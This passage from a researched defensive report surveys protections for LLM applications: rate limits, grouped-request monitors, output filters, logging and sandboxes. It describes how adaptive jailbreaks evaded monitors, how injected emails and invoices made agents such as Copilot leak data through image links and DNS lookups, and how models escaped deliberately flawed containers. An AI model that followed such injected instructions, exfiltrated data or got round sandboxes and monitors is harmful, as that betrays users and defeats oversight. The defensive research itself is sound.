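The retailer's chatbot has no accounts, so the retailer might count flags by internet address instead. This is unreliable because people in an office or a university may share one address. The developers of Snowflake, a tool for getting around internet censorship, considered limiting requests by address but decided against it, partly because of shared addresses and partly because honest users often need several attempts to connect (*Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, 2026). Attackers can also change their address. OpenAI has alleged that the AI company DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection while copying OpenAI's models (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026).

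Another approach is to look for similar requests across all users, regardless of identity. Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that groups requests by meaning. When a group reaches five members, a language model checks a sample for signs of an attack. If it classifies the group as an attack, the defence blocks every later request in that group. The defence adapts the design in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), where the extra checks added little delay to 99% of requests.

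Grouping worked very well against existing automated jailbreaks, which send thousands of slight variations of one request. It cut one jailbreak's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%. Sabolić and colleagues then adapted the attacks. One version spread its requests so that no group grew large enough for review, and another misled the model that reviews the groups. Both succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases. Success here means that the defence let a harmful request through; the researchers did not check whether a model would have answered it.

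The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each request separately. Attackers can deliberately increase this share by mixing harmful requests with ordinary questions on a popular subject, which can get the whole subject blocked for everyone. With 250 such requests, 0.1% of all traffic, the researchers raised the share of harmless requests blocked by 5.2 percentage points. They built the defence from general-purpose models, so one with specially trained classifiers might make fewer mistakes.

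Similar requests don't have to come from one attacker, either. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares identical visible requests from a group that pools the answers and from unrelated users. A monitor that has access only to the requests can't distinguish the two cases.

### Few requests, long answers

The evidence that rate limits and attempt limits reduce jailbreaks is mostly indirect. It comes from arithmetic, recorded games and defences that researchers built for their own tests. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares the number of jailbreaks on a live service with and without such limits. A November 2026 test did measure ordinary limits, but on an emulated service and against an attack meant to exhaust the server rather than jailbreak the model.

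In that test, from *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that make a reasoning model express self-doubt and keep writing. They ran a small model on one graphics processor for 50 minutes, with a request every two to four seconds. A tenth of the requests were hostile, and the attacker had 20 accounts and five IP addresses. The researchers mainly measured how many requests the server was handling at once, which rises when long answers delay other requests.

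| Control | Requests running at once |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack, no control | 17.4 |
| Limit of 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute per user | 16.4 |
| Spending cap, attacker uses one account | 13.2 |
| Spending cap, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 |
| Temporary account block, attacker uses one account | 10.2 |
| Temporary account block, attacker rotates accounts | 14.3 |
| Temporary address block, attacker uses one address | 7.4 |
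| Temporary address block, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens per answer | 6.2 |

Per-user limits did almost nothing because each of the attacker's accounts sent so few requests. At the average pace, the service received about 1,000 requests in total, so each account sent around five in 50 minutes. The token limit probably failed for a similar reason. In a separate test on maths problems, the same attack produced answers of about 7,800 tokens in 92 seconds. That is about 5,100 tokens a minute, roughly half the limit.

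The spending cap gave each account $5, enough for about 100,000 tokens of output, so five answers of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens don't reach it. Account blocks came too late, because the server had already generated the long answers that triggered them. The cap on answer length worked better because it applies to every request from the start, but it can cut off a legitimate answer to a hard question. Jailbreaks usually need many tries and leave a record of refusals, so this test is weak evidence of how well attempt limits work against them.

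### When the attacker is not the user

Limits on users barely affect indirect prompt injection, because a fraudster who sends a hostile invoice has no account to limit. The fraudster can also send the same invoice to 100 companies. If the attack has a 1% chance of working at each, there is a 63% chance that at least one company loses its payment records, even though each company sees only one attempt.

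To avoid locking out the clerk, the company should count flags on a document against its sender. This would stop a fraudster who keeps using one email address, but it is a minor obstacle because senders can easily change addresses.

Caps on each *task* are more useful, because hostile content can make an agent run up its owner's bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attackers who control the results of an outside service that an agent already uses. The attacker returns an inflated result and encourages the agent to ask for more. Agents commonly resend everything so far with each new call to the model, so the company pays to process the same text repeatedly. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, the total input over *N* calls is

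*NP* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

With a 3,000-token prompt and 2,000-token results, 20 calls process 440,000 tokens and 40 calls process 1.68 million, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the bill. In 243 test runs on six families of models, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while harmless sessions cost at most $0.025. These amounts are small, but they could add up for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

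Zhang and colleagues set limits on prompt size, prompt growth, the number of repeated calls and total spending in the software around the model. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all ten attack-like sessions and let all 20 short harmless tasks finish. However, the recorded attacks could not adapt, and a real attacker could keep each session just below the limits. Fixed limits can also interrupt a long but legitimate job, such as a month-end reconciliation.

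Deleting old tool results saves money but often breaks tasks that depend on them. Across two model providers, agents completed only 2 of 12 such tasks when the software deleted the results, and 10 or 11 when it compressed them. Few developers seem to have added any of the four kinds of safeguard. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen public repositories of code for connecting agents to tools, and found a working safeguard in 17. Only one of the 17 limited cost.

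## Output checks and monitoring

An attack that gets past the input filters can still only do harm through the model's output. Stolen payment records would have to appear in an email, a link or a tool call, and weapon instructions in a reply. Software can check that output before anyone receives it. Logs of what the model read and did can help a company find attacks that these checks miss.

### What an output check looks for

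The simplest check is exact matching. The company lists strings that the chatbot must never reveal, such as a database password, and the software blocks any reply that contains one. A random 30-character password will practically never appear in a harmless reply, so false alarms are negligible. If the chatbot shows its answer while writing it, the software has to hold back the latest 29 characters, or most of the password will be on the screen before the match is complete.

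Schema validation works on outputs much as it does on inputs. If the invoice assistant must return an eight-digit invoice number, an amount and one of three statuses, ordinary code can reject anything else, including a paragraph of payment records. A little data could still get out, because a 16-digit card number fits into two invoice numbers. The code should therefore also check that each invoice exists.

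Neither method can recognise a dangerous explanation, because it has no fixed wording or format. Detecting one requires a classifier that reads the reply. A visitor can disguise a request in many ways but usually needs a readable answer, which the classifier can check. Coded answers are the exception, and they led Cunningham and colleagues to build their exchange classifier. The retailer's chatbot needs this screening, but screening would do little for the invoice assistant, because an email of payment records is a problem only if it goes to the wrong address.

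### Nine defences against an adaptive attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared output filtering with other common defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), using more than 20,000 attacks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

The test chatbot had a system message containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An attacker model tried to extract them. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten single-message attacks per round, kept the five that had leaked most, rewrote them based on the replies and added new approaches. A program scored each reply by searching for exact text. Each secret counted 0.30, the chatbot's name 0.10, and any run of seven or more words from the system message 0.05. A defence counted as broken when a reply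 scored at least 0.9, the total for leaking all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90 |
| Phrase filter and a model that screens inputs | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system message | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| System message ranked above the user's text | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
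| All defences except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds | – |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 rounds | – |
| All defences | Not in 500 rounds | – |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of each defence used alone. The combination of defences without the output filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no reply scored above 0.10, which is too low to include a secret.

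The output filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the system message. Nothing leaked when the filter was used, either alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, but the six runs they describe, at 5,000 attacks each, would come to 30,000.

The count of zero leaks depends on knowing the secret's exact form. The filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text, so the filter looked for much the same text that would have counted as a leak. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter without being counted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker kept its highest-scoring attacks, so the scoring gave it no reason to pursue encoded answers. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker's prompts cannot override a rule enforced by fixed code, but much weaker evidence that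 the secrets were safe.

Software can decode common encodings before it searches, but no list of encodings is complete. A lot of confidential information also has no fixed wording. For example, a model can reveal a planned price rise in many different ways. The filter may also block legitimate answers. If the retailer's system message contains its returns policy, a filter on the message's wording could stop the chatbot from quoting the policy to a customer. Deep and colleagues did not measure clean utility.

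They also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt and having separate software use them when needed. This protects passwords better, because the model can't leak a password it never received. Using a stronger model doesn't replace this protection. With their normal safety settings and no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked the three secrets. Gemini and GPT-5.4 took 10 rounds to reach their highest scores and Claude took 300, but each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude's higher number may be partly due to a weaker attacker.

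### Links, images and EchoLeak

A web address can carry data. Whoever runs a website can see the full address of each request it receives, so a request to an address with an account number added to the end reveals that number to the site's owner. If the model writes the address as a link, the user has to click it before the data is sent, but many applications fetch an image as soon as they display the reply, so an address written as an image source sends the data without a click.

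*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and add what it found to a link in characters the user could not see. The flaw became known in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

In January 2025, the firm Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in the same product, Copilot. The attack worked without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker first emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details into the address of an image.

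Three of Microsoft's controls failed to stop the attack. The screening classifier missed the email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Copilot's software removed outside links from replies but did not recognise one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that fetched pages from other sites on request.

A more robust check would first convert the reply into the form the user will see, then remove every address that is not on a short list of approved sites, so that it works however the model wrote the link. The company also has to make sure that no approved site forwards requests to other sites.

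Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral, who seem to rely on other reports, mention changes that strip images and some links from outside content, and options to restrict Copilot's use of outside emails. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

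*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a later zero-click leak of work tickets and documents from Atlassian's assistant, despite company-level controls on its web searches. (Shi and colleagues' filter is also called PromptArmor.) Microsoft's June 2026 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, covers another Copilot flaw that could reveal data, though it required some action by the user. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and recorded no exploitation.

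Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. This makes the assistant less useful to employees, who often want to open the source of an answer. A retailer's chatbot can allow only links to the retailer's own site and still be almost as useful.

### What to log

David C advises companies to work out what an attacker might want from the system and how the system normally behaves. The invoice assistant might normally open one supplier's emails, read the matching purchase orders and send one email to an address on file. Reading a year's payment records or writing to a new address would stand out, even if the invoice looked harmless. An assistant that does many kinds of office work has no such clear pattern, so its monitor will miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

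A useful log contains the user's request, each passage the model read and its source, the reply, every tool call with its details, and every failure or blocked output. Recording the source matters because the attacker may try to conceal it. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen no sign that an outsider was involved. The log also needs its own copy of the text, because the original may be deleted. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes a criminal tool that hides instructions in calendar invitations, including an instruction to delete the prompt once the agent has sent out the data.

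Failed attacks are worth logging because attackers rarely succeed immediately. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, each defence that broke did so abruptly, after a long run of attacks that mostly leaked nothing. The occasional early leaks tended to be fragments of the instructions rather than secrets. With security rules at the start and end of the prompt, about 105 of 2,770 attacks (3.8%) leaked something. A monitor that caught such fragments would probably have raised dozens of alerts before the secrets leaked.

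Failed tool calls can give a similar warning, but some calls fail for harmless reasons. Suppose the invoice assistant makes ten calls per task and each has an independent 2% chance of failing. Three or more will fail in about one task in 1,160, so at 200 tasks a day, an alert set at three failures would go off by chance about once every six days, which is manageable. But in practice failures cluster, and an hour-long problem with the email server could set off the alert on every task.

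The victim may get no warning if the attacker practises elsewhere. A fraudster who can buy the same assistant can refine the invoice on their own account, and the victim's logs will then contain only the version that works.

Evidence of an attack can also be on the provider's computers. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, let a crafted email make the agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send the results to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the customer's browser and office computers might have no record of the request that sent the data, because it came from the provider's servers. A company that uses a hosted agent should therefore find out which of the provider's logs it can see.

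Agents resend earlier text with every call, so the log's size depends on whether the software saves that text every time or only once. For the 20-call task in the earlier billing example, the log would hold 440,000 tokens of input if it saved repeats and 41,000 if it didn't. At roughly four bytes per token and 200 such tasks a day, it would grow by about 128 gigabytes a year with repeats and 12 without. Either amount is cheap to store for one assistant, though scanned invoices would add to it.

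The harder problem with logging is privacy. A full log of the invoice assistant duplicates the payment records, and a log of the chatbot contains whatever customers told it. The company can restrict who reads the logs, mask account numbers, and delete the full text sooner than the list of tool calls, but each of these measures makes incidents harder to investigate. For example, a company that kept full logs for 30 days and learned of EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 could have looked back only to mid-May, although the flaw had existed since January or earlier.

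Companies may want another language model to read the logs, since nobody can read them all. That model will receive any hostile text in the logs, so it shouldn't have tools that an attacker could use.

### How long detection and response take

Microsoft took about five months to fix the 2024 Copilot flaw and about four to fix EchoLeak. ShadowLeak was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August, up to two months later. These times run from discovery by researchers to repair, so they don't measure how long a real attack would go unnoticed.

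An assistant can email out payment records in seconds. Staff who read an alert an hour later cannot get the records back, but may be able to prevent the next theft. A rule that automatically pauses the assistant after three failed calls would act sooner, but in the example above it would also pause the assistant unnecessarily about every six days. To stop the first email too, the software has to hold it until a check has finished.

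After an attack, the company should switch off the affected tools, replace any password the model could read, and look for other messages from the same sender. It also has to remove the hostile text from wherever it is stored. If an invoice containing that text stays in the mailbox, the assistant can follow the attacker's instructions again the next time a clerk asks about that supplier.

A company can't calculate its monitor's detection rate from its logs, because the logs don't show which attacks the monitor missed. It can estimate the rate by sending harmless test injections through the live service. If 40 of 50 tests raise an alert, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This estimate applies only to attacks similar to the tests.

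### Attacks in the wild

The largest count of injections on live web pages comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other sources raised the total to 15,387.

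Few of these resemble the hostile invoice. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 1,500 others are meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the injections found in the web archive. 54 templates account for 95% of the cases, partly because a search for known phrases finds mostly unoriginal attacks.

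In the study, only 43% of the phrase matches in the web archive were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news about injection. Google scanned the same archive for an April 2026 report and also found that most of its initial matches were harmless. A company that monitors a web-reading agent by searching for familiar phrases should expect many false alarms.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 13 models on pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injections in at most 8% of cases, a rate reached when smaller models read pages converted to plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2 to 1.1%. Applications therefore seem to take a larger risk when they convert a page to plain text without first removing hidden passages.

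Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the counts behind this percentage.

Some attackers want money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses", reported in December 2025, whose page contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a live review system. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text pushing AI agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

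Web scans don't cover email, which is how an attacker would reach the invoice assistant. Besides the October phishing campaigns, the best evidence of injection by email is the tools criminals are selling. Proofpoint found tools for planting injections in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells email security and has an interest in the threat, but it also says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers. It attributes this to criminals having had little reason to switch to attacking AI systems while deceiving people still works so well.

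## Sandboxes for code that an AI agent runs

An agent that runs code can do a lot of damage in the seconds before anyone reads an alert. The invoice assistant, for example, checks a supplier's sums by writing and running a short program. If a hostile invoice has influenced that program, the program can read any file and contact any server that the assistant's user account can. A sandbox restricts this access from outside the model, so its limits hold regardless of what the invoice contains or what the model does.

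### Four levels of isolation

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the sandboxed program can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and the network. Programs use it through system calls, for example to open a file or connect to an address. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind one of them may let a program take over the whole machine.

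Operating-system restrictions are the lightest method and generally the weakest. The program still uses the host's kernel but can make fewer kinds of request to it. A *namespace* gives a program its own view of a resource, so a program in an empty network namespace has no network to connect to. A *system-call filter* rejects chosen requests to the kernel. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, sets up namespaces for a single command, and Seatbelt does a similar job on Macs. *Sandlock* (2026) presents another tool of this kind, with a target start-up time under 10 milliseconds. The paper also notes that bubblewrap doesn't support a list of permitted hosts, so developers have to control network access some other way.

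A container packages a program with its own files and libraries, and runs it with namespaces and caps on memory and processor use. Docker is the best-known software for running containers. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites measurements in which containers ran at close to normal speed, with most of the slowdown in reading and writing data. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container.

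A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and sits between the container and the host. The main example is Google's gVisor. According to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), a component called Sentry handles most system calls itself, and another called Gofer passes read and write requests to the host. The host's kernel therefore receives fewer kinds of request. But gVisor lacks some system calls and cannot run as many programs as Docker, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

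A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Hostile code that takes over this kernel must still exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software to reach the host. Firecracker, which AWS uses for its cloud services, is a common choice. Each microVM uses memory for its own kernel and takes longer to start than a container.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Time to start |
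|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and any files left visible | Under 10 milliseconds (Sandlock's target) |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | 0.57 seconds |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The parts of the kernel that gVisor itself uses | 0.68 seconds |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and the virtualisation software | 2.4 seconds |

The last three start-up times are for a complete container and come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system. In *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025), booting a fresh Firecracker microVM for a tiny calculation took only just over 150 milliseconds. Loading a saved copy of an already booted microVM is even faster.

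These delays matter only if they occur often. The invoice assistant might start one sandbox per invoice, and a clerk would hardly notice 2.4 seconds. A programming agent might run 300 short commands in an afternoon. Starting a new microVM for each command would add 12 minutes, compared with three seconds if each start took 10 milliseconds. The company could instead start one microVM and keep it open for the whole session, but then a hostile command could affect all the later ones.

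### Measured differences between products

Controlled measurements of sandboxes for agents are scarce. In the most detailed comparison, *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five products on the same server with their default settings. They counted how many different system calls each product made to the host during a data-processing job, and ran 28 checks for host details visible to the sandboxed code. They also tested whether that code could reach 14 features that attackers have used to break out of containers or gain control of a kernel.

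| Product | Type | Different system calls to the host | Host details exposed (of 28) | Risky features reachable (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 12 |

The first two measures support the usual ranking from containers to microVMs. Daytona even exposed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which an attacker could use to recognise the machine later.

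The last column counts features that code can reach, not successful escapes, which is why it seems to contradict the ranking. A reachable feature is also less dangerous in a microVM, where the call usually goes to the guest's own kernel. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from inside Daytona attacks the host directly. Arrakis has the highest count partly because its standard image lets sandboxed programs reach an interface for creating more virtual machines.

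A product's settings can undo much of the protection its isolation method offers. Docker normally blocks 44 system calls, but Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns this filter off. Products also differ in how often they update their isolation software. The developers of that software usually released a fix on the day a flaw became public, but the default version of Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted product had not changed for 399 days, and Arrakis had last updated its engine in February 2025. For a company comparing products, how quickly each one passes on security fixes may matter more than the choice between two microVMs.

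*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether models could break out of containers, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try. It gave models a command line inside containers with deliberately planted flaws, and found that the models could identify and exploit those flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved so much of the benchmark that the benchmark no longer distinguishes the strongest models. These results are a good reason not to rely on a misconfigured container, but they don't show how often a well-configured one fails.

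Nobody appears to have published the trial that would be most useful to a company, in which testers run the same agent against the same injections with and without a sandbox and count the thefts.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a developer's own computer and normally asks for permission before most of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for these commands, built on Seatbelt for Macs and bubblewrap for Linux. The sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it is meant to limit the damage if, for example, an injected instruction in a project file gets Claude Code to run a script that tries to steal the developer's login keys.

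Before the script starts, the operating system limits which files the script can access. It can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others that the developer has added. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. The script can therefore open the login keys unless the developer has denied access to them.

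The operating system also stops the script from connecting directly to outside servers, including the attacker's. On Linux, the script runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to Anthropic's proxy, a program that relays traffic.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the script can't alter it. It checks each requested host name against a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. If the script tries to connect to the attacker's server, the developer normally sees a prompt asking whether to allow the unfamiliar address. A company can instead have the proxy block every host not on the list, which is safer if developers tend to click "yes".

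Child processes, the programs that a command starts, inherit the same limits. Otherwise, the script could launch a second program outside the sandbox to send the keys.

A sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. A script with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, which by default includes most files on the computer. A script with unrestricted write access could change a file that the developer's computer runs automatically, such as a terminal's startup script. That file would later run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full network access. For this reason, Claude Code blocks changes to certain files even inside the project folder, including its own settings and the scripts that the version-control software Git runs automatically.

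Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts might help security indirectly, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them, but Anthropic did not report whether its staff made better decisions about the remaining prompts. In the same announcement, it claimed that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection, but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

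### Gaps around the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, as do MCP servers, which connect the agent to other services. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file that contains a key therefore does not stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening it.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude Code may ask to rerun it without them. The developer usually has to approve this, but an existing permission rule for that command can let it run without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. A company can disable both behaviours centrally.

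These exceptions exist because the restrictions break ordinary tools. Docker does not work inside the sandbox, and most database software can't connect because it ignores the proxy. Developers can list commands to run outside the sandbox, but those commands run with the developer's full access. If one of them acts on a file in the project, the agent may be able to rewrite the file first and so control what happens outside the sandbox.

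For unsupervised work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same restrictions to everything Claude Code starts. It rates the set-up effort as low for the wrapper, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine.

Even then, a connection to an approved site can carry data out. Allowing all of github.com, for example, also allows connections to an attacker's account there. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and trusts the host name that a program gives. Anthropic warns that code may be able to use this to reach hosts that are not on the list. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a similar problem in Vercel Sandbox, a flaw in how it enforced its list of approved destinations. A short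 list of narrowly defined sites is safer, and it is safer still to give no network access to code that doesn't need it.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

An attacker can still use a stolen password or access token after the sandbox is deleted, so it is safest never to give the code one. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy that handles communication with GitHub. The proxy checks that credential and the request, for instance to make sure that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

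On a developer's own computer, Claude Code can mask credentials in a similar way. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. A program that prints the credential or saves it in a log exposes only the placeholder. The developer has to list each credential to mask and let the proxy decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. The developer should also name the hosts that may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will insert it in requests to any allowed domain.

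Hostile code can still misuse a credential it cannot read. While the sandbox is running, the code can send any request the rules permit through the proxy, such as one that adds a harmful change to the permitted branch. But the attacker can't take the credential elsewhere, and the company can check requests and cut off access in one place.

### The Amazon Bedrock AgentCore case

AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a Code Interpreter that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. Customers could choose a network setting called Sandbox mode, which AWS's documentation described as an isolated environment with "no external access". In September 2025, the security firm BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still look up domain names. BeyondTrust (2026) describes the finding in detail and also quotes AWS as promising "complete isolation".

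Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to turn the site's name into a numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, which forwards the request until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and read the names that people look up. Code in the sandbox could therefore put stolen data into the names it looked up, and the attacker could put new commands into the replies, even if the code never connected to the site itself.

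Each lookup in BeyondTrust's test carried at most about 45 bytes of data, so a 100-kilobyte file would need more than 2,200 of them. The method is slow, but fast enough for passwords or a list of payments. That many lookups would stand out to a company that monitored them.

The attacker first had to get code to run in the interpreter. BeyondTrust did this by putting instructions in a spreadsheet that an agent might receive for analysis, much like the hostile invoice. The amount of data at risk depended on the interpreter's *role*, the set of permissions that AWS attaches to running code. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and every password in its secrets manager, and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. Code that analyses one spreadsheet needs almost none of this access. Because other parts of AgentCore could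 use the same roles, a developer could easily give the interpreter a role meant for something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem to AWS |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it |
| 20 October | BeyondTrust demonstrates full remote control through lookups |
| 1 November | AWS installs a first fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix |
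| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation and leave the behaviour |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April | Unit 42 publishes similar findings |
| 15 April | AWS blocks this route in Sandbox mode |

AWS maintained that the service was working as expected because Sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3, but it rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. AWS fixed it 226 days after the first report but only 30 days after publication, so public attention may have changed the company's priorities. Until AWS changed the documentation, customers who relied on the original description had little reason to suspect a gap.

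Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, reported that Unit 42 had independently discovered the same route. He also found weak protection on the internal service that gives a microVM its temporary credentials. AWS made stronger protection the default for new agents in February 2026.

On 26 April, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala tested all three of the interpreter's network settings. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, he found that Sandbox mode no longer resolved external domain names and could connect only to S3. He believed that AWS had closed the gap before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but BeyondTrust's date of 15 April is more reliable because the company was in direct contact with AWS.

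Gebala also tested VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's own private network and which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation. His private network had no route to the internet, yet code inside it could still look up google.com because AWS's standard DNS resolver answered. The lookup failed after he added a DNS firewall that allowed only AWS's own domain names. The basic firewall costs $0.60 per million lookups. He didn't set up a server to receive stolen data, so the test shows an open route but not a completed theft. His before-and-after comparison is one of the few controlled tests of an egress control for agents.

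A DNS firewall is not enough by itself either. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, warns that such a firewall does not stop code from connecting directly to an IP address. Gebala's network blocked these connections because it had no route out. A company needs both the firewall and a network with no route out.

AWS's *Resource management* documentation now describes Sandbox mode as having limited external network access, with S3 available for data. Gebala notes that hostile code might steal files by copying them to an attacker's own S3 storage if the interpreter's role permits it, though he did not test this. AWS's automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, flags any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode would pass even without the lookup firewall.

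Later discoveries also involved permissions. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described two flaws that BeyondTrust found in AWS's Python toolkit for AgentCore. A function for installing software packages could run part of a package's name as a command. AWS replaced an incomplete list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too, and AWS released a second fix in version 1.18.1. The Firecracker isolation held throughout, so the commands stayed inside the microVM, but they could still read the credentials of any role attached to it. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach a role to code that does not need AWS services.

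On 8 October 2026, the security firm Zenity published an attack that could obtain a public AgentCore agent's AWS credentials with one chat message. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored passwords for other services. AWS did not consider this a vulnerability. Obtaining the credentials had become harder in February, and Zenity found that AWS had narrowed the default role's permissions between June and the end of September. A company that created its agents earlier should check the role they use, since the new default may not change existing roles.

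### The invoice assistant in a sandbox

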